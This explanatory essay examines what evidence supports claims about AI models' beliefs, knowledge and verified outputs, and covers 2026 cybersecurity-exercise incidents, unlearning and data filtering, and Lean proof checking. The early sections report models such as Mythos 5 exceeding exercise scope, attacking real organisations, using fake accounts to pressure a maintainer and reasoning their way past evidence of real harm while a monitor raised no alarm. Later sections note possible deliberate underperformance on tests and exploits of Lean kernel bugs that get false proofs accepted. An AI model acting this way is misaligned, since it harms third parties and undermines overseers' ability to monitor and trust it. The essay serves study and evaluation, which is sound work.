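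The neutral prompt also starts a separate conversation, and MASK assumes that the model has the same belief in both conversations. That is plausible for a famous fact but much less plausible for a judgement that depends on the conversation itself. A model may judge a piece of evidence correctly when it sees that evidence alone but misjudge it in the middle of a long task, and something like this happened in the summer of 2026.

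### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The assessment concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet a simulation, and that Anthropic should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on its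 own statements.

UK AISI had been more careful about a separate incident in its own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". In that incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

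"The model knew it was real" can be true of only part of the situation. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was a real company but did not recognise that the company was off limits. It assumed that the exercise covered the company, which shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

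After running checks, an unreleased research model wrongly decided that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. It then broke into other organisations' systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It backed off every time when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never when the sentence said that the internet was simulated. Because its conduct depended on whether its reasoning described the target as real or simulated, there is a good case that it acted on a false belief, however badly it had formed that belief.

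Anthropic adds that this model always admitted at least some bias when questioned. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the question accused the model of explaining away signs that the internet was real, and models often agree with accusations.

### What the replays of Mythos 5 found

The hardest case is the Mythos 5 run in which the model published a malicious package to a public software repository. Its reasoning included an early statement that doing this in the real repository would be wrong, and a later conclusion that the internet was probably simulated.

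Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the original run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model called the evidence real after 1 per cent of its actions and treated it as part of the simulation after 72 per cent. After the other 27 per cent, it did not address whether the evidence was real.

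This suggests that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but the two situations were not quite the same. The fresh copies were asked a direct question and had not been told that there was no internet access, so they could reasonably have read the same evidence differently. A good simulation might also look real, so the 79 per cent would be more informative if compared with the figure for results from a simulated system.

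Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that operators would not read (27 per cent, against 13 per cent otherwise).

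When the model did admit some risk, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, it took back the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs, but they could be if the model had no settled belief and made a new judgement each time. MASK would classify such answers as showing no belief.

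Both organisations then changed the model's context and let it continue, with another model simulating the outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the summary of earlier work that a model receives when a long task exceeds its context window.

| Change | What Mythos 5 said | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Technical signs that the system was real (Anthropic) | Said that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11% | Acted outside the exercise in about 45%, much as before |
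| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet (Anthropic) | Not reported | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope (Anthropic) | Not reported | Stopped in 90% if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Sixteen clarifications that the maintainer was real and uninvolved (UK AISI) | Usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person | Continued in all 25 replays |
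| The same, with an instruction not to attack (UK AISI) | Not reported | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The first row makes it hard to infer what the model believed from what it did. If the model acts the same way whether or not it writes that the target may be real, the attack itself is no evidence of its belief. The second row counts against the claim that Mythos 5 had known all along, because in that case being told so should have made little difference.

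UK AISI's replays seem to show the opposite, since the model carried on despite 16 clarifications. This may be because of where the clarifications appeared. They were in a summary of earlier work, and Anthropic's reminder of scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Mythos 5 may have failed to use information that it could state correctly when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues took the answers and the attacks from separate continuations, so their results do not show that the model had the answer in mind while attacking. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with attacks contained any reasoning about real harm.

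The wording of the question also mattered. Six of seven models often still attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave the most. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every bad reason favoured "simulated", which is suggestive, but the maintainer was real, so there were plenty of good reasons to conclude that and anyone arguing for "simulated" would have needed bad ones. Stronger evidence of motivated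 reasoning is that Mythos 5 gave more bad reasons than less capable Claude models did.

Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's internal states in words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. The tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

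A monitor that relies on a model's stated beliefs can repeat the mistake in Anthropic's July account. When Anthropic applied one of its newer monitors to the Mythos 5 run, the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated, and it raised no alarm.

### Wording that fits the evidence

Each kind of evidence supports a fairly narrow statement:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
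|---|---|
| An unprompted statement | "It wrote that this was a test in 2 per cent of runs" |
| An answer to a later question | "It identified the test when asked" |
| A probe | "Its internal states distinguished these test prompts from these ordinary ones" |
| A change in behaviour | "It behaved differently when told that it was being evaluated" |
| A MASK result | "Under pressure, it contradicted its consistent neutral answer" |
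| Evidence shown to a fresh copy | "It could recognise the evidence as real outside the task" |
| A replay | "It continued, or stopped, when given this information" |

Saying that a model "knew the target was real" requires more than any one of these. The model should have correctly said that the target was real before it acted, without being asked a leading question, and it should seldom say the same of simulated targets. Opus 4.7 comes closest to meeting this standard, because it wrote that the company was real and then attacked it. The evidence supports saying that Mythos 5 had strong signs that its target was real, acknowledged the risk when asked early in the run, and went ahead without settling the question. That is serious misconduct even if the model never knew that the target was real. Saying that it lied about the simulation would require better evidence of what it believed at the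 time.

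## Claims that a model does not know something

A single wrong answer doesn't show that a model is unable to produce a fact, although a single correct answer can show that it is able to, as long as luck is an unlikely explanation. A model that answers "4,000 mg" when asked for the American limit for Extra Strength Tylenol might have given the correct answer, "3,000 mg", if the tester had worded the question differently or let it reason for longer.

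The evidence needed to say that a model does not know a fact depends on the rule for "knows". Under the strict rule that Calderon and colleagues use, a model that fails one of the four questions does not know the fact. Under the looser fill-in-the-blank standard, a tester has to show that no wording of the prompt produces the right answer. The strict rule suits a hospital that wants to rely on a model's answers, but it does not suit a developer who claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because someone who wants the information can keep rewording the request until one version works.

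### Failures caused by weak elicitation

A model may fail a test because the testers gave it a poor chance to succeed. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It estimates that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about particular models. Only 21.2 per cent of the full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

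*Frontier Lag* describes a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The results would show only that this model failed under those conditions.

Small handicaps can also compound. If nine features of a test each let a model show 95 per cent of what it can do, and the losses multiply, the model shows only 63 per cent (0.95 to the ninth power). If each feature lets it show 90 per cent, the total falls to 39 per cent. This is a simplification, since a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another.

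### What a run of failures shows

Suppose that every try is independent and has the same probability p of producing the fact. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. Eypasch applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, and found upper bounds from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

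If a model fails to produce a fact in 100 tries, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3 per cent. After 3,000 failures, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. In a million similar tries, a model at the first bound would give about 30,000 correct answers, and a model at the second about 1,000. The harm these answers could do depends partly on whether users can tell them from the wrong ones.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to tests of harmful outputs. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73.1 per cent chance of giving no harmful responses on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites the paper reviewed had 2,100.

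### When the 3/n rule misleads

The bound holds only for the kind of prompt that the tester sampled, and only if the tries are independent. If a tester tries ten wordings ten times each and every try fails, that gives 100 failures but a sample of only ten wordings, so up to 26 per cent of similar wordings might still work.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count attempts differently. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used directly as n in the formula. A reported rate of 0 per cent is even less informative if the developer does not give the number of attempts, because a small rate may have been rounded down to zero.

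The bound also applies only to what a model produces, not to what it has stored. In *Inside-Out*, a probe sometimes ranked the correct answer first even though that answer never appeared in 1,000 samples from the model. The rule puts the chance that the model produces such an answer with that prompt below 0.3 per cent, but the model may still have stored it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each prompt will produce an unwanted output, which gives testers information even from prompts that have not yet produced it. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, so testers can use a small sample to forecast the highest probabilities in a larger one. In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecasts about misuse were within a factor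 of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. The forecasts assume that users send the same kind of prompts as the testers did.

Multiple-choice tests need a different calculation, because a model that knows nothing will still get some answers right. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest of four options scored 46 per cent on a public test of biology knowledge related to misuse. A tester who expected 25 per cent from guessing might conclude that a model knew some of the material when it had only learned to prefer long answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed items that three other models could answer without seeing the question.

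### Training a model to forget

Claims of ignorance matter most when the knowledge could help someone cause serious harm. A developer can try to remove such knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which researchers call unlearning. The developer can also filter the subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Early unlearning methods often made knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and found that rewording a question or putting five worked examples in the prompt could raise accuracy on the "forgotten" material more than tenfold.

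Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal. If Y is the correct answer to a question and U(θ) stands for the model's parameters after unlearning, a method has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. After a model unlearns this fact, its parameters should look the same as they would if the true year were 1949, apart from chance differences in training.

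Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They took facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the retraining did not teach those 157 facts, any that came back must have been in the model already, apart from lucky guesses. They summarised the result as a recovery rate:

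recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods tested, so most of the information was still in the model. These results are for cases where unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent.

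The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for two of the methods when the facts were invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model. That may be close to complete removal, because the rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 per cent on four-option questions, blind guessing would give a recovery rate of 31 per cent. Deeb and Roger warn that testing on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is on facts from the original training.

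These experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, and methods have improved since. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used the same retraining test on a cybersecurity benchmark and reports that accuracy after retraining was markedly lower with its new method. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) instead suggests a repair, in which the developer saves the parameter changes from unlearning and adds them again after any later training. This could work for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but people who download a model to recover its knowledge have no reason to apply the repair.

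### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about biology that people might misuse. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents, with no apparent loss of ability on other subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the removed kind of text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

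Later studies found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They then trained the models on medical articles until each one predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that point as an unlearned model, and a model trained on data with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as many.

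Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by interrupting ordinary training every 50 steps with a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They call this suppression. The table shows how much medical text their models with about 1 billion parameters needed to catch up with an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
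| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20× |

The filtered model in this table caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' models had still not caught up after 300 million. The models and subjects differed, but much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles. The filter had removed a fifth of the training text, and a model could hardly relearn medicine from one novel's worth of text, so it had probably learned mostly how medical articles are written. Anyone who says that a model's ignorance "survives retraining" therefore needs to say how they measured it.

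### Four claims that sound alike

"The model won't tell you" and "the model doesn't know" can describe the same failed request, but they give very different protection.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses to say | It declines requests, including reworded ones | Stops casual users, but a new wording or further training may get the answer |
| It cannot recall the fact | It fails ordinary questions, with and without thinking | Makes accidental disclosure unlikely, but a prompt that supplies familiar context may bring the fact out |
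| It has not encoded the fact | It fails in familiar contexts, and retraining on other facts does not help | Lasts longer when outsiders can modify the model, but does not stop it from using a document that states the fact |
| It cannot work the fact out with search | It fails with search, documents and time to reason | Covers people who give the model tools, but only tools and sources like those in the test |

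A model can refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer, so a refusal is no evidence that it knows. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the one that had never seen medical words and phrases refused about twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data.

Tests for encoding can miss facts. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models sometimes answered all four questions about a fact correctly without thinking, even though the priming tasks had found no sign of it. This happened for fewer than 0.5 per cent of facts in every model. But GPT-5 failed the priming tasks for only about 5 per cent of facts, so up to a tenth of the facts it seemed to lack could be misses of this kind. This check would also miss facts that are stored but hard to recall.

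The fact that a model has not encoded some information gives little protection once the model can search for it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with a passage containing the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models worse at using the passages, but no safeguard withstood further training combined with a passage. The researchers note that a search tool that finds the information for a model could also find it for a person, so the model may add little in such cases.

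### Whether absence can be established

No set of tests can cover every prompt, tool and training method, so a critic can always say that a better attempt would have succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is true of their own attacks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls all developers' evaluations lower bounds on what a model can do. Outsiders may have better software, more computing power or better ideas, and a model may deliberately do badly on the test.

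This is a good objection to saying flatly that a model does not know something, but it is much weaker against a claim that states how hard the testers tried. Medicine has the same problem when researchers find no harm from a drug in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* similarly recommends that developers publish the elicitation conditions with their results. For example, a developer might report that five specialists, with search tools and two weeks each, could not raise a model's accuracy above chance. That report would remain true even if a sixth specialist succeeded later.

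Testers can strengthen a claim that a model does not know something by showing that their method finds knowledge when it is present. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays until it was 98 per cent accurate, then trained it to hide some of them, which cut its accuracy on the hidden ones to 35 per cent. Retraining the model on some of the hidden birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to 83 per cent. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The method therefore distinguished hidden facts from absent ones in this case. Deeb and Roger point out that it might miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place in the model.

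The stated effort also has to be realistic for the people the developer is worried about. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens of further training is not very much, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, overcoming suppression took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the number used to train the model. Good training text on a dangerous subject may be much harder to get than computing power. The benchmark and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, though nobody yet knows how much of that work an attacker would need to repeat. A claim that a model lacks certain knowledge should therefore specify the attacker's effort in expert time and data costs as well as training steps.

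The amount of testing needed also depends on whether the developer keeps control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards if someone finds a cheaper way to recover the knowledge. Once it releases a model for download, it cannot recall the copies, so the testing budget needs to be well above what a likely attacker could spend today.

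## Outputs verified by a proof checker

A claim that an output is verified is easier to settle than a claim that a model lacks some knowledge, because it concerns one existing output and testers don't have to worry about prompts they did not try. Mathematics allows the firmest verification, since software can check every step of a proof. AI companies said that a program called Lean had checked many of the results they announced in 2026.

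That assurance is about the strongest evidence we can have about an AI output, provided that Lean checked the right statement. Lean checks a statement in its own formal language, while most readers see a different one, written in English in a paper or press release.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This check has too many steps for people to do by hand, so they use programs called proof checkers. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

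A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* gives a tiny example:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The name is "two_eq_two" and the statement is 2 = 2. The proof belongs after "by", but here "sorry" is a placeholder for the missing proof. Replacing "sorry" with "rfl", a command that shows both sides of an equation are the same, completes the proof.

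Lean's front end expands short commands like this one into a full proof, in which every step applies a basic rule or an earlier theorem. It passes the proof to the kernel, a small program that checks each step. In Lean's logic, every statement is a "type" and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks that the object has the type it should. The kernel does this without relying on the front end, which *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) calls "untrusted by design". For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

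Earlier failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is verified. A model that proves a theorem on one try in a thousand would fail most tests of knowledge, but one proof that the proof checker's kernel accepts is enough to verify the theorem. This is safe only because the kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof. If a checker sometimes accepted wrong proofs, more attempts would make it more likely to accept one.

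Proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, people translated proofs into Lean and similar languages by hand. Hales estimates that this work took about 20 person-years for the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about stacking spheres, and the result was 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its models had produced in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than anyone will read.

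The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained what to check instead in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, using only the standard axioms?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? (The usual way to find out is to run a second, independent kernel.)

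Software can answer most of the last three. The first question needs someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

### Whether the statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks correct:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

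The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed. No proof of it would compile, and anyone who knows Lean could see the mistake in these two lines.

A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous if it makes the theorem easier to prove than if it makes the theorem false. Suppose a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem excluded zero but covered only exponents divisible by four. Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century, so Lean would accept a correct proof of it. A company could announce that Lean had verified "Fermat's Last Theorem", and nothing in Lean's output would contradict the announcement.

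The statement is much harder to read when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement uses an AI-generated library, including about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem means. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, which are exceptions that fit none of the list's infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

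He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning works for some mistakes. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so a proof would be no evidence against that mistake.

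### What Lean checked in OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 with Lean code, or 40 per cent, although elsewhere in the same post he gives the share as around 45 per cent. In about 38 of the 290, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls that result already an impressive achievement. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal proofs were incomplete.

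About 250 of the 722 papers have code that states the main result, so it is wrong to describe the other two thirds as "checked in Lean". Three of the papers without code have already been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake Lean would have caught. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet checked many of the papers with code against all four questions, though he has no reason to expect failures.

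It is easy to overstate a result this way in good faith. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the pages of its own AI-written website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove. Another 20 discrepancies still need to be corrected. In most of those, the file proves something exact about its own definition, but the page describes the real thing that the definition represents. The auditors were also AI agents, so they may have missed some discrepancies.

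### The Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, shows how much can depend on the formal statement. The theorem is that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. They decided to check it before releasing it.

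*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 25 November 2026), a committee report, states that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the object it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote its own, stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

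Lean would have accepted the proof of the weaker theorem anyway. It took specialists weeks to notice the gap. In an earlier statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were still checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, was easier in this respect. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added a formal statement of it to Mathlib more than a year before an AI-written proof appeared in November 2026. Anyone checking the proof could therefore compare its final line with a statement written by people who had no stake in whether the proof succeeded. Yang–Mills theory had no such reference, so the committee had to work out what a correct statement would require.

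A developer could copy this arrangement for other open problems by having outside experts write the formal statement first. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes a tool for this called comparator. One person supplies a file with the statement, another supplies a proof, and comparator guarantees that the proof is of that statement, assuming, among other things, that the kernel is correct.

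### Compiling the code

Compiling the code makes Lean process every file and pass every proof to the kernel. For a small project, a reader can do this on a laptop. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

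Few readers have such a machine, so most have to take someone's word for the result. Ideally, that person is independent of the developer, as Buzzard was. Compiling Lean code can run other programs that the code contains, so Buzzard ran it inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer.

Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files stopped compiling under version 4.36.0 because Lean's developers had changed some commands that the proofs used. The site's authors repaired both files without changing what they prove, so the failures were no evidence that the theorems were false. A claim that a file compiles therefore needs to name the version of Lean, just as a claim about a model needs to name the model's version. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for checking the files did so.

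### Which axioms the proof uses

Code can compile without proving anything. Lean reports no error for a proof that contains "sorry", only a warning, and it lets users add any axiom they like, including a false one. A reader can find out what a theorem depends on by typing "#print axioms" and its name. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the list for a finished proof should contain at most three entries:

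- **propext**, which treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- **Classical.choice**, which lets a proof pick an element from any type known to have one.
- **Quot.sound**, which makes related objects equal once a proof has grouped them together.

If "sorryAx" appears, part of the proof is missing. Lean's reference manual warns that this axiom can prove anything.

*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a false proof that shows why the list matters. The company's researchers had found that Lean handled a certain request in two different ways. When they asked for a one-character piece of text from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled program gave back the whole original text. Using both answers, they could prove that an empty string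 equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so they could then prove Fermat's Last Theorem too.

Lean's editor marked the proof with the usual blue ticks, but the proof's list of axioms had a fourth entry beyond the standard three, which showed that it relied on the compiler as well as the kernel. The kernel had no bug. Anyone who printed the list would have seen the extra axiom, but could not have concluded from the list alone that the proof was false. Some legitimate proofs use the same axiom to save time on long calculations, and a claim based on one of them should mention that it also relies on the compiler.

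Even a correct list of axioms can change between Lean versions. *The Footprint Moved* includes a one-line theorem about remainders that used two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, because the newer version derived a fact the proof needed by a different route. The theorem had not changed, and all three axioms are standard, so most mathematicians would not care. The change did matter for that website, because several of its pages had stated that their proofs avoided Classical.choice.

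Printing the axioms does not protect a reader from code that changes how Lean interprets a statement. An imported file can give familiar notation a new meaning. According to Lean's manual, the basic checks are therefore meaningful only if the reader trusts whoever wrote the file not to do this. Comparator is safer for code from a stranger or from a model trained to get proofs accepted.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

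All of these checks assume that the kernel works. In the summer of 2026 people began to find bugs in it, often with help from AI. Lean's release notes for 22 July (Lean, 2026) describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a false theorem, but it did not affect comparator.

A more serious case, involving the Collatz conjecture, followed within days. The conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep applying one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception.

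On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry". Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", which no correct kernel should accept. He reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

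Lean lets users define types nested inside one another. According to de Moura, the bug was that the kernel dropped an unused part of some nested definitions without checking it. A proof could include a malformed expression there and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but the proof used code that sent the definition directly to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for 28 July (Lean, 2026), the trick worked even with comparator.

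Nanoda did check that part of the definition. However, the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. The old version wrongly accepted the hidden expression. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Two kernels that rarely make mistakes would very seldom make the same one by accident. The Collatz proof combined an expression that one kernel never checked with a flaw in the other, which did not happen by accident. A second kernel therefore protects much better against honest errors than against a person or program searching for a proof that both will wrongly accept.

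Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival system called Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems build complicated definitions from a few simple principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that work cannot produce a false theorem. He also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compared the extra checker to a spare car that breaks down too.

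His point about size is a good one, because the bug was in the kind of machinery that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel. His point about independent checkers is weaker now, because two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from published false theorems, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the first one missed. How independent the second kernel is also matters. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its programmers had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

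It is also unclear how often a model would try this without being asked. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had told it to.

### Kernels proved consistent

Breitner thought the real solution was a checker that had itself been proved correct. His first design justified each step in set theory while it ran, but was too slow. He then supervised Anthropic's Claude models as they wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that "consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. That is, all the definitions and theorems can be interpreted as facts about sets, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction.

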